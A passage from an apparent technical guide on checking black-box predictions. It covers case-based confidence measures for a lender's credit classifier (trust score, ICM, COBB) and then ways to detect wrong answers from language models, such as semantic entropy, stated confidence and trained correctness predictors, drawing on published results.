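Past cases can also support a mistake. Most past borrowers who resemble the identity theft victim defaulted again, so they support the classifier's wrong refusal.

Premraj and Shepperd (2005), in *Assessing Case Base Quality*, suggest testing whether similar cases have similar outcomes before using a case base to predict numbers, such as the share of a loan that the lender will lose. They use Mantel's randomisation test, which measures, across every pair of past cases, how closely similarity in inputs matches similarity in outcomes. The test then shuffles the outcomes among the cases many times and repeats the measurement. If the real outcomes give no better a match than the shuffled ones, the lender has little reason to trust similar past cases. A good result applies only to the case base as a whole, which may still contain regions where similar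 cases are misleading.

### The trust score

Jiang and colleagues designed the trust score for black boxes whose own scores rank their predictions badly. It requires the predicted label and a set of labelled examples, usually the training data. For the lender, it works like this:

1. Divide the examples by true outcome, into borrowers who repaid and borrowers who defaulted.
2. For each borrower, find the distance to the tenth-nearest borrower in the same group. A long distance means that the borrower is unusual for that group.
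3. Remove a fraction α of each group, starting with the most unusual borrowers.
4. For a new applicant, measure the distance to the nearest remaining borrower with the predicted outcome, and the distance to the nearest one with a different outcome (the nearest unlike neighbour).
5. Divide the distance to the unlike neighbour by the distance to the borrower with the predicted outcome.

The simplest version uses the straight-line distance between two applications, after the lender has put all the features on a common scale. Suppose the classifier predicts that an applicant will repay. The nearest borrower who defaulted is 2 away and the nearest who repaid is 5 away, so the trust score is 2/5 = 0.4. A score below 1 means that the applicant is closer to a borrower with the other outcome, which is a warning that the prediction may be wrong. If the distances were swapped, the score would be 2.5.

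Removing unusual cases protects the score from freak examples and recording errors. Suppose the borrower at distance 2 repaid, but a clerk recorded a default. The other defaulters are far from that borrower, so step 3 probably removes the record. If the next defaulter is at distance 8, the score rises to 8/5 = 1.6 and the false warning disappears.

However, the same step can remove a genuine exception. Suppose the classifier refuses a victim of identity theft, and the nearest defaulter is at distance 2. An earlier victim, who repaid, is at distance 1, and the next nearest borrower who repaid is at distance 6. With the earlier victim in the case base, the score is 1/2 = 0.5, a useful warning that the refusal may be wrong. But few people with an old default repaid, so the filter may well remove the earlier victim, which would raise the score to 6/2 = 3. Jiang and colleagues choose α by testing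 several values on the training data, which favours whatever works for most cases.

The score also doesn't measure how unfamiliar an applicant is. Distances of 40 and 20 give a score of 2, the same as distances of 2 and 1, even though in the first case no past borrower is at all similar. A lender worried about unfamiliar applicants should look at the distances as well as their ratio.

### What the theorem guarantees

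Jiang and colleagues prove that the black box agrees with the best possible classifier when the trust score is very high and disagrees when it is very low. That imaginary classifier always picks the outcome with the higher true probability for each application. The proof assumes that when an applicant is clearly closer to the typical cases of one outcome, that outcome is the more likely one. An applicant is clearly closer if the smaller distance divided by the larger is below 1 − γ, for some margin γ.

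With unlimited data, a trust score below 1 − γ then means that the black box disagrees with the best possible classifier, and a score above 1/(1 − γ) means that it agrees. If γ is 0.2, these thresholds are 0.8 and 1.25. The theorem doesn't cover scores in between.

With limited data, the lender can only estimate where the typical cases lie. If *ε* is the largest error in that estimate, *d* the distance to the predicted outcome and *r* the ratio of the two distances, the lower limit falls to

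1 − γ − (*r* + 1) × *ε* / (*d* + *ε*).

If the distances of 2 and 5 in the example are the true distances, an *ε* of 0.5 lowers the limit from 0.8 to about 0.67. The score of 0.4 is still below that. But if *ε* is 2, the limit falls to exactly 0.4, and the guarantee no longer applies.

A prediction can agree with the best possible classifier and still be wrong. Suppose 60% of people with a certain income, debt and job repay their loans. The best possible classifier predicts repayment for all of them and is wrong 40% of the time. A black box that does the same may have a high trust score, since no classifier could do better with the same information. Jiang and colleagues say that the score can identify unreasonable predictions, but that the theorem doesn't guarantee it can predict mistakes.

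The theorem also shows why data with many features is difficult. One part of the bound on *ε* shrinks in proportion to *n*<sup>−1/(2*D*)</sup>, where *n* is the number of examples and *D* the number of features. Halving that part takes 2<sup>2*D*</sup> times as many examples, which is 16 times as many with two features and about a million times as many with ten. But features are often correlated, as income, rent and savings are. Jiang and colleagues prove that if the data lies near a surface with fewer dimensions, the rate depends only on that smaller number of dimensions, which the lender doesn't need to know.

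Distances also become less informative as the number of features grows, because the nearest and furthest cases become almost equally far away. *CORE* (2026) describes a related problem called hubness, in which a few points are the nearest neighbours of a disproportionate number of others. An unfamiliar input can then seem closer to familiar ones than it is.

### How well the trust score finds mistakes

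Jiang and colleagues tested the trust score on five small public datasets, using three kinds of black box: a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability). They used half of each dataset to build the score and the other half to see how many of the lowest-scoring predictions were wrong. The trust score consistently found mistakes with higher precision than the model's own score. But when they trained a digit-recognition network for longer, its accuracy rose and the trust score's advantage shrank.

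On larger image sets, Jiang and colleagues found little or no improvement over the model's own score, even though they measured distances between the networks' internal features instead of between pixels. They called the result on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of image, "essentially a negative result".

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Birds of a Feather Trust Together*, compared the trust score with the model's own score on more data, including records of credit-card default. They also proposed a learned score, NeighborAgg. For each possible label, it finds several nearest training cases and converts their distances into similarities. A small neural network then combines these similarities with the black box's probabilities. They train this network on separate labelled examples to predict the true label. The score is the probability the network gives to the black box's label. The network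 can learn how much weight to give the neighbours for each label, whereas the trust score uses a fixed formula.

The table gives their AUROC results for three datasets:

| Data | Black box | Model's own score | Trust score | NeighborAgg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letters | Logistic regression | 0.853 | 0.958 | 0.991 |
| Letters | Random forest | 0.939 | 0.910 | 0.965 |
| Letters | Neural network | 0.907 | 0.885 | 0.950 |
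| Satellite data | Logistic regression | 0.881 | 0.916 | 0.934 |
| Satellite data | Random forest | 0.903 | 0.885 | 0.912 |
| Satellite data | Neural network | 0.844 | 0.881 | 0.918 |
| Card default | Logistic regression | 0.652 | 0.616 | 0.676 |
| Card default | Random forest | 0.689 | 0.597 | 0.693 |
| Card default | Neural network | 0.690 | 0.602 | 0.697 |

On the letters, the trust score helped a lot with logistic regression, which draws only straight boundaries and can't use much of the information in the neighbours. With the two more flexible black boxes, the trust score did slightly worse than the model's own score.

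On the card-default data, which matters most to our lender, the trust score was worse with all three black boxes. This is probably because people who default and people who don't often have similar records, so it is largely chance whether the single nearest case is a defaulter. NeighborAgg was better than the model's own score, but by less than 0.01 for the random forest and the neural network, and no method in the table ranks credit mistakes well.

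### Counting the cases for and against

van der Waa, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable confidence measures for decision support systems*, wanted a confidence value that users could understand and check. Their Interpretable Confidence Measure, or ICM, looks at several neighbours at once, so a single freak case does less damage. It has four steps:

1. Update: add the newest case with a known outcome to the case base and remove the oldest.
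2. Selection: find the *k* past cases most similar to the new one.
3. Separation: divide them into S⁺, whose true outcome matches the current prediction, and S⁻, whose outcome differs.
4. Computation: give each case a weight *w* and calculate

C = (sum of *w* over S⁺ − sum of *w* over S⁻) / (sum of *w* over all *k* cases).

The result lies between −1, when every neighbour contradicts the prediction, and +1, when every neighbour supports it. In the simplest version, ICM-1, every weight is 1, so three supporting neighbours and seven contrary ones give C = (3 − 7)/10 = −0.4. This value, which is not a probability, means that the contrary evidence exceeds the supporting evidence by 40% of the total.

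ICM-2 and ICM-3 give closer neighbours more weight, which can reverse the result. If the three supporting cases are very similar to the applicant and each have a weight of 0.9, while the seven contrary cases each have a weight of 0.3, then C = (2.7 − 2.1)/4.8, or about 0.13. ICM-3 also adjusts how fast the weights fall with distance, based on how far apart the selected cases are. In the tests, this made it the least sensitive to the choice of *k*.

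ICM-1 becomes useless when *k* is very large. If 90% of all past borrowers repaid and *k* covers the whole case base, ICM-1 gives every predicted repayment a score of 0.8 and every predicted default a score of −0.8, whatever the application contains.

Van der Waa and colleagues tested ICM-3 on heart-disease records and handwritten digits, each with three kinds of black-box model. They counted a confidence value as accurate if it was zero or positive for a correct prediction, or negative for a wrong one. ICM-3's values were about as accurate as the models' own scores. ICM-3 also worked with a case base about a tenth the size of the training data.

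These results are limited evidence that the measure can find mistakes. The digit models were right on 97% to 99% of test images, so a measure that returned +1 every time would have been 97% to 99% accurate without finding a single mistake. The heart models were wrong more often, with an accuracy of 74% to 78%, but their test set had only 76 patients.

The same problem affects their best-known practical result. A neural network predicted when a ship would drift from its position, so that an operator could step in. ICM-3 classified its predictions as right or wrong with 87% accuracy, but whether that is good depends on how often the network was right. In interviews, though, operators understood ICM better than two alternatives.

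The update step is a more distinctive advantage. Van der Waa and colleagues made an artificial dataset and changed its pattern after the first 100 cases. As new cases replaced old ones, ICM-3 recovered almost as well as a continuously retrained random forest. A lender would have to wait much longer for this benefit, because it may take years to find out whether a borrower repays. Discarding the oldest cases could also leave the lender with no records from the last recession when the next one begins.

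### COBB and the second opinion

Gates and colleagues took a different approach with COBB ("Case-based cOnfidence for Black Box"), which makes its own prediction from past cases and compares it with the black box's. In their tests, both COBB and the black box predicted numbers, so suppose the lender wants to know what share of a loan it will lose. COBB finds the most similar past loan and predicts the share that the lender lost on it.

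COBB also estimates how far to trust the case-based answer, using a method that William Cheetham developed in the 1990s. *System and method for estimating a measure of confidence in a match* (Cuddihy and Cheetham, 1998) describes an early system of this kind, patented for General Electric. In Gates and colleagues' version, the possible signs of a reliable answer include how similar the best match is, how many of the *k* nearest cases share its answer, and how similar those cases are on average.

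To learn which signs matter, the system removes each past case in turn and predicts it from the others. A decision tree then picks the signs that best separate good predictions from bad ones. For each chosen sign, the system fits a curve that estimates the error from the sign's value, then converts that estimate into a confidence. An error below 5% gives a confidence between 0.75 and 1, an error of 5% to 10% gives one between 0.5 and 0.75, and a larger error gives one below 0.5. The final confidence is the average across the chosen signs.

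Gates and colleagues tried three ways to turn this into confidence in the black box. The simplest takes the gap between the case-based confidence and the distance between the two answers. This has an obvious flaw. If the case-based system has a confidence of only 0.1 and the answers are 0.9 apart, the formula gives the black box a confidence of 0.8. Another way applies Cheetham's curves to the case-based confidence and the distance between the answers. The most consistent was a weighted average:

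confidence = [3 × (1 − distance) + 0.25 × case-based confidence + 1.5 × competence + 3 × accuracy] / 7.75.

Distance is how far apart the two answers are, on a scale from 0 to 1. Competence is the range of problems that the case base can solve, and accuracy is the black box's overall accuracy. An automatic search for good weights produced the four numbers.

Suppose the case-based confidence is 0.6, competence is 0.7 and accuracy is 0.9. If the two answers are 0.2 apart, the result is (2.4 + 0.15 + 1.05 + 2.7)/7.75, or 0.81. If they are 0.8 apart, the result falls to 0.58.

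COBB ranks loans almost entirely by how much the two systems disagree. Competence and accuracy describe whole systems, so they are the same for every loan and don't affect which loans look most doubtful. Only the disagreement, with a weight of 3, and the case-based confidence, with a weight of 0.25, vary between loans. Raising case-based confidence all the way from 0 to 1 has only the same effect as moving the two answers 0.083 closer together.

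Each method's score is a Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if confidence always falls as the black box's error rises and about 0 if the two are unrelated. Accuracy in the table is the share of answers within an acceptable distance of the truth.

| Data | Cases | Black box's accuracy | Correlation, weighted average | Correlation, case-based confidence alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer hardware | 209 | 23.7% | weak to moderate | almost none |
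| Student grades | 649 | 97.6% | weak to moderate | almost none |
| Airfoils | 1,503 | 9.4% | very strong | almost none |
| SML | 4,137 | 70.2% | very strong | very strong |

Gates and colleagues expected case-based confidence to be a good guide by itself and were surprised when it failed on three of the four datasets. The failure makes sense in hindsight, because having many similar past cases makes the case-based answer more reliable but doesn't show whether the black box gave the same answer.

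The strong result on airfoils may be due in large part to the black box's poor accuracy. Suppose the true loss on a loan is 50%, the case-based system predicts 52% and the black box predicts 80%. The systems disagree by 28 points, almost all of it because of the black box's error, so the disagreement is a good sign that the black box is wrong. If the two predictions were swapped, the disagreement would be just as large, but the black box would be nearly right and the warning would be false. COBB is mainly meant to check a black box that is more accurate than the case-based system, but none of the four datasets provided a test with an accurate black box and an inaccurate case-based system.

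### What counts as similar

All of these methods depend on how they measure similarity. In the earlier lending example, borrowers repay only if their income and loan are in the same currency. Suppose an applicant earns dollars and wants a dollar loan. One past borrower matches the applicant on both currencies but differs in age, job, region and savings. Another matches on everything except the loan's currency. An ordinary distance measure puts the second borrower closer, even though that borrower defaulted and the applicant will repay.

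Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*, compared four measures of similarity:

- The features themselves, all with equal weight.
- The features, weighted by how much each matters to the black box on average.
- The features, weighted by how much each matters to the prediction in question.
- The SHAP explanations. Two cases are similar if each feature contributed about the same amount to the black box's score in both.

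They argue that cases with similar features may be poor evidence about a prediction if the black box processed them very differently. For example, a fraud model might apply separate rules to transactions above and below $10,000, so its predictions for two nearly identical transactions could have unrelated reasons.

Weerts and colleagues trained random forests on three public datasets and on real fraud data from a Dutch bank. They then simulated an analyst who compares each alert with its *k* nearest past cases. The analyst becomes more confident in the alert if those cases were real positives, and closer cases count for more. They checked whether this confidence ranked real positives above false alarms better than the black box's own score did.

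Averaged over *k* from 1 to 500 neighbours, the simulated analyst mostly did better than the black box's score on three datasets, including the fraud data, and worse on the fourth. Using cases with similar SHAP explanations gave the best results on every dataset but one. On the fraud data and one other dataset, the analyst needed about 20 neighbours to beat the black box's score, so showing only the closest case would probably not be enough.

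SHAP contributions add up to the score, so cases with similar explanations also have similar scores. The neighbours therefore show how often the model was right when it gave about the same score for about the same reasons. This resembles calibration, but for one small group of cases at a time. If the model refused an applicant because of the postcode with the closed factory, the nearest cases would be other refusals for the same reason. These could expose the mistake if the lender knew whether those applicants would have repaid.

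Comparing images by their raw pixels rarely makes sense, because moving a digit slightly to the left changes most pixel values. Researchers usually compare the network's internal features, as Jiang and colleagues did, but outsiders can't see those features. Explanations based on them are also harder to follow. Van der Waa and colleagues warn that a more complex similarity measure may be more accurate but leave users unable to judge whether the selected cases are alike.

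### Where the model has failed before

The trust score and ICM use the outcomes of similar cases. A lender that has kept the model's past predictions can also check whether the model was right about those cases. In *Explaining Probabilistic Fault Diagnosis and Classification using Case-based Reasoning*, Olsson, Gillblad and colleagues use the model's accuracy on the most similar past cases as the confidence in a new prediction.

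Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, take a similar approach using distances. Their score, Δ-KNN, compares a new input's distance to past inputs that the model got wrong with its distance to those it got right. In its basic form, the score is log(*v*/*u*), where *v* is the distance to the *k*-th nearest wrong prediction and *u* is the distance to the *k*-th nearest right one. The formula looks much like the trust score, except that it groups past cases by whether the model was right, not by outcome.

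Heng and Soh base this on a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. It implies that a system should rank inputs by how much more common they are among correct predictions than among wrong ones. For a given share of correct predictions rejected, this ranking lets through the fewest mistakes. They prove that Δ-KNN approaches this ideal ranking as the numbers of right and wrong predictions grow. However, a good model leaves few wrong predictions to compare with.

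Earlier mistakes can also help a user understand a flag raised by another method. *How to build trust in AI systems with misclassification detectors* (Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a handwritten 9 that a network read as a 5. When a detector flags the prediction, the paper's system retrieves the most similar digits that the network had earlier misread as a 5. The user can see a pattern in the mistakes, but the retrieved digits don't make the flag more accurate.

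### Comparisons with the model's own score

Several other large comparisons have found the model's own score hard to beat. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) compares nine confidence scores, including the trust score, on six sets of medical images. None of the more advanced methods consistently beat the network's top probability. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* also finds that the top probability does best, in a broader comparison. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews such work and concludes that elaborate alternatives rarely detect failures better.

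Distances to past cases have done especially badly in two recent tests. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) covers models that identify molecules from measurements of their mass. On a relative error measure where lower is better, the best nearest-neighbour score got 0.886, while the model's confidence got 0.30.

In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network on small colour photographs and measured how far each new image was from the centre of its predicted class. This distance had an AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.923 for the network's top probability. The 5,000 predictions ranked safest by distance included 48 mistakes, compared with 8 when ranked by top probability. Combining the distance with two confidence measures gave 34 mistakes, so adding distance made the confidence measures worse. Gogulapati suspects that the most confident predictions all have scores so close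 to 1 that a little noise from the distance scrambles their order.

This was a single training run with a very simple distance, and Gogulapati didn't test the trust score. On handwritten digits, however, Xiong and colleagues found a higher AUROC for the trust score (0.964) than for the model's own score (0.905), and NeighborAgg shows that combining neighbours with confidence can help. A lender should therefore use its own records to test any case-based score against the black box's own score. It should also consider that searching a large case base for neighbours takes a lot of computation and memory (*Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, 2020).

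### Why shared training data weakens a second opinion

Gates and colleagues gave the black box and the case-based system the same training data, and described the result as an independent view. The two systems reason differently, so the case-based one can catch mistakes that come from how the black box learned. But it can't correct a fault in their shared data. In the postcode with the closed factory, the past cases most similar to a new resident may well be the same defaulters that the black box learned from. If so, both systems make the same mistake, and their agreement makes the prediction look more reliable than it is.

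Disagreement between the two systems can catch far fewer mistakes when both tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose the black box gets 400 of 10,000 predictions wrong, the case-based system gets 1,000 wrong, and the lender flags every disagreement. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on only 40 predictions, so the lender flags the black box's other 360 mistakes along with 960 correct predictions. If shared data causes both systems to fail on half of the 400, the lender catches only 200 mistakes and flags 800 correct predictions. Precision falls from 27% to 20%, even though each system is as accurate as before.

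Training data is even less suitable for checking where the model has failed before. A flexible model can fit its training examples almost perfectly, so it makes few mistakes on them even in regions where it does badly on new cases. Johnsen and colleagues therefore recommend using data the model wasn't trained on to set the threshold for flags.

The lender's own later loans would make a better case base, because the vendor's model wasn't trained on them. But they don't include outcomes for refused applicants. The nearest past cases to a refused applicant are the few similar people who got a loan anyway, perhaps because a loan officer knew something reassuring about them. These borrowers may have repaid more often than the refused applicant would, and comparing the applicant with them would then make a sound refusal look doubtful.

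## Which signs of error does a language model show from outside?

Suppose the lender also uses a language model to answer its staff's questions about loan rules. An employee asks how much notice a borrower must give before repaying early, and the model answers "thirty days". The methods described so far don't help much in checking this answer.

A classifier picks from a short list of labels and can score each one, whereas a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its probabilities apply to exact wordings. If it would write "thirty days" 40% of the time, "30 days" 35% of the time and "sixty days" 25% of the time, no wording has a probability above 40%, even though the model gives the same answer 75% of the time. Many vendors also hide these probabilities or reveal only a few of them. Past cases are harder to use too, because few earlier answers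 have the same text and it's unclear which ones count as the same outcome. The lender can still record whether each earlier answer was right.

An outsider can use three signs of error: disagreement between repeated answers, the model's stated confidence, and the output of a separate predictor trained on past answers marked right or wrong. Checking for disagreement requires no records, but it misses mistakes that the model makes every time. Stated confidence is useless for some models and moderately useful for others. Trained predictors have outperformed the models' own confidence in several tests, but they need thousands of marked answers to similar questions.

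### Disagreement between repeated answers

Language models choose their tokens partly at random, so asking the same question again can produce a different answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used this to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary. Their method works like this:

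1. Ask the question *N* times.
2. Group the answers by meaning, so that "thirty days" and "30 days" go together.
3. Work out the share *p* of the answers that falls in each group.
4. Calculate the semantic entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, adding up over the groups.

If seven of ten answers mean thirty days and three mean sixty, the entropy is −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.3 log 0.3), or about 0.61 with natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and about 2.3 if all ten differed. The lender would flag any question with entropy above some threshold. With short answers, it could count how many match instead.

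An audit from August 2026 shows how much this can help and what it costs. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested the small language model that Apple builds into its devices and makes available to app developers, who can't see its probabilities or inner workings. They asked each question five times and withheld the answer if the five disagreed too much. On 103 factual questions, confident wrong answers fell from 57.3% of all questions to 4.9%. Accuracy on the answered questions rose from 42.7% to 82.8%, but coverage fell to 28.2%. In whole numbers:

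| | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every question answered | 44 | 59 | 0 |
| Withheld when five answers disagree | 24 | 5 | 74 |

The method removed 54 wrong answers and 20 right ones. This is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is more than 0.37 times the benefit of a right one (20 divided by 54), which is likely for questions about loan rules. But the user gets an answer to fewer than three questions in ten, and each one takes five times as much computation.

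Of the 74 withheld answers, 73% would have been wrong, but this precision would fall if the model made fewer mistakes. If a model were right 90% of the time and the same shares of its right and wrong answers were withheld, only 18% of the withheld answers would be wrong. A better model would probably give more consistent answers when it is right, so the real figure should be higher than 18%, but the lender would have to measure it.

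Pandey and colleagues also asked questions with false premises, as if an employee asked about the fee for a type of loan that the lender has never offered. The model confidently made up an answer to 69.1% of 110 such questions. Repeated sampling, tested on 76 of them, cut the number of invented answers from 57 (75.0%) to 2 (2.6%). Invented details tend to change from one attempt to the next, so sampling is well suited to catching them. However, a system that never answered would have got a perfect score on this test, because none of the questions had a right answer.

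Signs that take less computation to obtain did much worse. Pandey and colleagues trained a classifier to tell right from wrong among 3,019 confident answers, using 15 features that a user can see, such as length and hedging words. Its AUROC was only 0.55. In a separate test, response length had an AUROC of 0.51 on factual questions and 0.68 on mathematics problems, compared with 0.75 and 0.79 for agreement among five samples.

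### Mistakes the model makes every time

Repeated sampling measures how stable an answer is, but a false answer can also be stable. If the model gives the same wrong answer with probability *q* each time, the chance that all *n* samples agree on it is *q*<sup>*n*</sup>. For *q* = 0.6, this is about 8% with five samples and less than 1% with ten. For *q* = 0.95, it is about 77% and 60%. If the model learned an outdated rule about early repayment and always repeats it, taking more samples will not reveal the mistake.

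Estimates of how often a model repeats the same wrong answer vary widely. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that a small Llama model gave ten identical answers for about 12% of its mistakes on a reading test. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on seven sets of questions. All the samples fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions a model got wrong, depending on the set. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62, so it was at best a weak signal of error.

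Some of this failure is due to how Pawar and colleagues grouped the answers. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped answers whose embeddings were similar enough. Two financial summaries that differ in a single figure could easily end up in the same group. The 99% came from financial summaries. On those, calculating entropy directly from the degrees of similarity, without groups, raised GPT-5.4's AUROC from 0.49 to 0.75, which shows that the grouping had hidden differences between the samples. On a reading test, the same change raised the AUROC only from 0.48 to 0.55.

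Token probabilities can help when the vendor reveals them. Pawar and colleagues averaged the model's token uncertainty across samples and measured how much its confidence varied between them. For GPT-5.4, the resulting score had a higher AUROC than standard semantic entropy on all seven datasets, ranging from 0.56 to 0.81. But when all the samples had the same meaning, between 21% and 56% of the wrong answers looked more certain than a typical right one.

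Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (March 2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. Many of one model's answers had zero entropy, including both right and wrong ones. A simple classifier, called a probe, could partly separate the right answers from the wrong ones by using the model's internal activations to predict whether its answer would be right. Combining entropy with the probe generally worked better than entropy alone across four small models and three sets of questions.

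Adding the probe helps most when the user can tolerate few mistakes. Testing one model on biomedical questions, Phillips and colleagues found that the entropy-based methods couldn't get the error rate down to 15% unless they withheld nearly every answer. Adding the probe made lower error rates possible. However, the lender can't read a vendor's activations, so it needs a second signal that it can measure from outside the model.

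### Asking the model how confident it is

The simplest second signal comes from asking the model how likely its answer is to be right. This was useless with Apple's model. Its stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100 and had an AUROC of 0.47 on factual questions, slightly worse than guessing.

Larger models do better, but many are still overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports the confidence that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, attached to 123 answers in one version of a question-answering test. The model gave 118 answers a confidence of 90 or more, averaging 98.4, but only 81.4% of them were right. Of the five answers with lower confidence, four were wrong. A lender that flagged every answer below 90 would be right about most of its flags but catch only 4 of the 26 mistakes. Anthropic's Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels and was closer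 to calibrated.

Stated confidence can still be useful for ranking. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and give its odds for each. They removed 13 after an audit and let it attempt the other 87. The odds predicted which conjectures it would settle with an AUROC of 0.714. That score is better than it may sound, because the model had already left out the problems it considered hopeless, which would have been the easiest to rank.

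A newer model doesn't necessarily state its confidence more accurately. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, so lower is better. Within each generation of a model family, the larger model scored better. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models in the test, had the worst score of any model, 0.367, compared with 0.103 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A lender that relies on stated confidence should retest it whenever the vendor changes the model.

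### A predictor trained on marked answers

If the lender keeps the model's past answers and marks them right or wrong, it can train a second model to predict which new answers are right. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) did this in *Generalized Correctness Models* with Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model. Its input is the name of the answering model, the question and the full text of the answer. It outputs "yes" or "no" for whether the answer is right, and the probability of "yes" is the confidence score.

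The predictors were trained on answers to MMLU, a large set of exam questions in many subjects, with roughly 10,000 training examples for each answering model. One kind of predictor was trained on a single model's record, and the "generalized" kind on the records of eight models. The table gives the AUROC for three answering models. The "own score" is the probability that the answering model gives to "yes" when asked whether its answer is right.

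| Answering model | Own score | Predictor trained on its record | Predictor trained on eight models' records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-70B | 0.584 | 0.803 | 0.849 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.643 | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.877 |

The last column is most surprising for Phi-3-mini and Qwen3-32B, because neither was among the eight models. A lender could therefore start with a predictor trained on other models' answers while it builds up its own record. For Llama3-70B, the generalized predictor allowed 30.0% more coverage than the model's own score at an error rate of 5%. Qwen3-32B's own score was already good, and the predictor improved on it only slightly.

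Training on several records also beat self-assessment when the model was the same. When Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to judge only its own answers, it had an AUROC of 0.835. When they trained it on all eight records, it had an AUROC of 0.867 on those same answers.

Removing parts of the generalized predictor's input showed what it relies on. With only the question, it had an AUROC of 0.781 on the answers of a small Llama model. Adding the chosen option raised this to 0.852, and adding the full text brought it to 0.890. So the predictor learns which questions are hard and which wording tends to accompany mistakes, but it also uses its own knowledge of the subject to judge the answer. If it learned the same outdated rule about early repayment as the model, it may well approve the wrong answer.

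Xiao and colleagues also tried a version without training that is much closer to case-based reasoning. They stored each past question with its answer and its mark, and used embeddings to find the five records most similar to the new question and answer. They then gave these records to a language model, which estimated the chance that the new answer was right. When Qwen3-32B judged Gemma3-27B's answers, the past cases raised its AUROC from 0.725 to 0.796. With the smaller Qwen3-8B as judge, AUROC fell slightly, from 0.738 to 0.726, so the judge apparently has to be fairly capable to benefit from past cases.

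Predictors transfer less well to new kinds of questions than to new models. Xiao and colleagues tested a predictor trained on MMLU on trivia questions. It ranked the answers as well as a predictor trained on trivia (AUROC of 0.896 against 0.895), but its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the trivia-trained predictor. Adjusting its scores with 5% of the trivia data reduced the calibration error to 0.031.

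Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, show what can happen without that adjustment. They trained a selector on 8,000 marked answers to trivia questions and used it to decide which answers from Qwen3-14B to show. On new trivia questions, the selector showed 30.9% of answers, compared with 20.2% using the model's own calibrated score, and the error rate among shown answers was 14.5% rather than 23.0%. On a second set of questions, the selector still ranked answers better than the model's own score (0.787 against 0.648), but 43.0% of the answers it showed were wrong. It did worse than a system that never answers under a scoring rule that penalised mistakes heavily.

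The marks can also be wrong. Terven and colleagues used a program to mark answers against lists of accepted wordings. When they checked 150 responses by hand, they found 40 right answers that the program had marked wrong. They had chosen the sample for variety, so 40 in 150 isn't the overall error rate, but a lender that marks answers this way could train its predictor to flag unusual wording as a likely error.

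### Is a model the best judge of its own answers?

It seems natural that a model should be better than an outsider at telling when it is likely to be wrong. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training two large models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to judge both their own answers and each other's. The AUROC results were:

| Answers from | Judged by Qwen2.5-72B | Judged by Llama3-70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
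| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.838 | 0.784 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.875 | 0.788 |

Llama was worse than Qwen at judging Llama's own answers. Qwen scores higher on the exam, so it can more often recognize a wrong answer. To reduce this advantage, Xiao and colleagues hid the answers and had each model predict from the question alone whether the answer would be right. Qwen and Llama were then almost equally good at predicting Llama's success (0.753 and 0.747). Qwen predicted its own success somewhat better than Llama did (0.763 and 0.732), but across all their experiments, models had no consistent advantage in predicting their own success. In a test of five smaller models without any training, Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five, and Mistral-7B judged its own answers worse than any of the other four did.

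Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, suspected that such tests hide a real advantage of using a model's own activations. Two models are both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and about 75% of mathematics questions, so a sign that one will fail is also a sign that the other will. The researchers therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, and used probes to predict a model's success from its own activations or from the other model's.

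Ashuach and colleagues found that the model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematics. The model may therefore have some private information about whether it can recall a fact. But they had to read the activations to get this information, so their result doesn't show that the lender could get it by asking the model.

Some evidence also supports training a model to assess itself. Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to train models to mark the questions they could solve. On mathematics, two small models trained this way scored 0.84 and 0.85 on a measure that combines both kinds of error, where 1 is perfect. Probes and small add-on modules, which leave the original model unchanged, scored between 0.62 and 0.73. But these alternatives all used the same solver, so the comparison doesn't show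 how well a different model would have done with the same record of successes and failures.

Studies of whether models can predict their own behaviour, rather than their own mistakes, have mixed results. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), an outside model given a record of another model's behaviour predicted that model better than the model predicted itself from the same record (correlations of 0.28 and 0.19). *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also finds no advantage for self-prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) does find an advantage, since a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behaviour more than another model's explanations did.

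I think the lender should use the most capable judge it can afford when assessing answers from outside, whether or not that judge is the model that gave the answer.

### Training a model to decline

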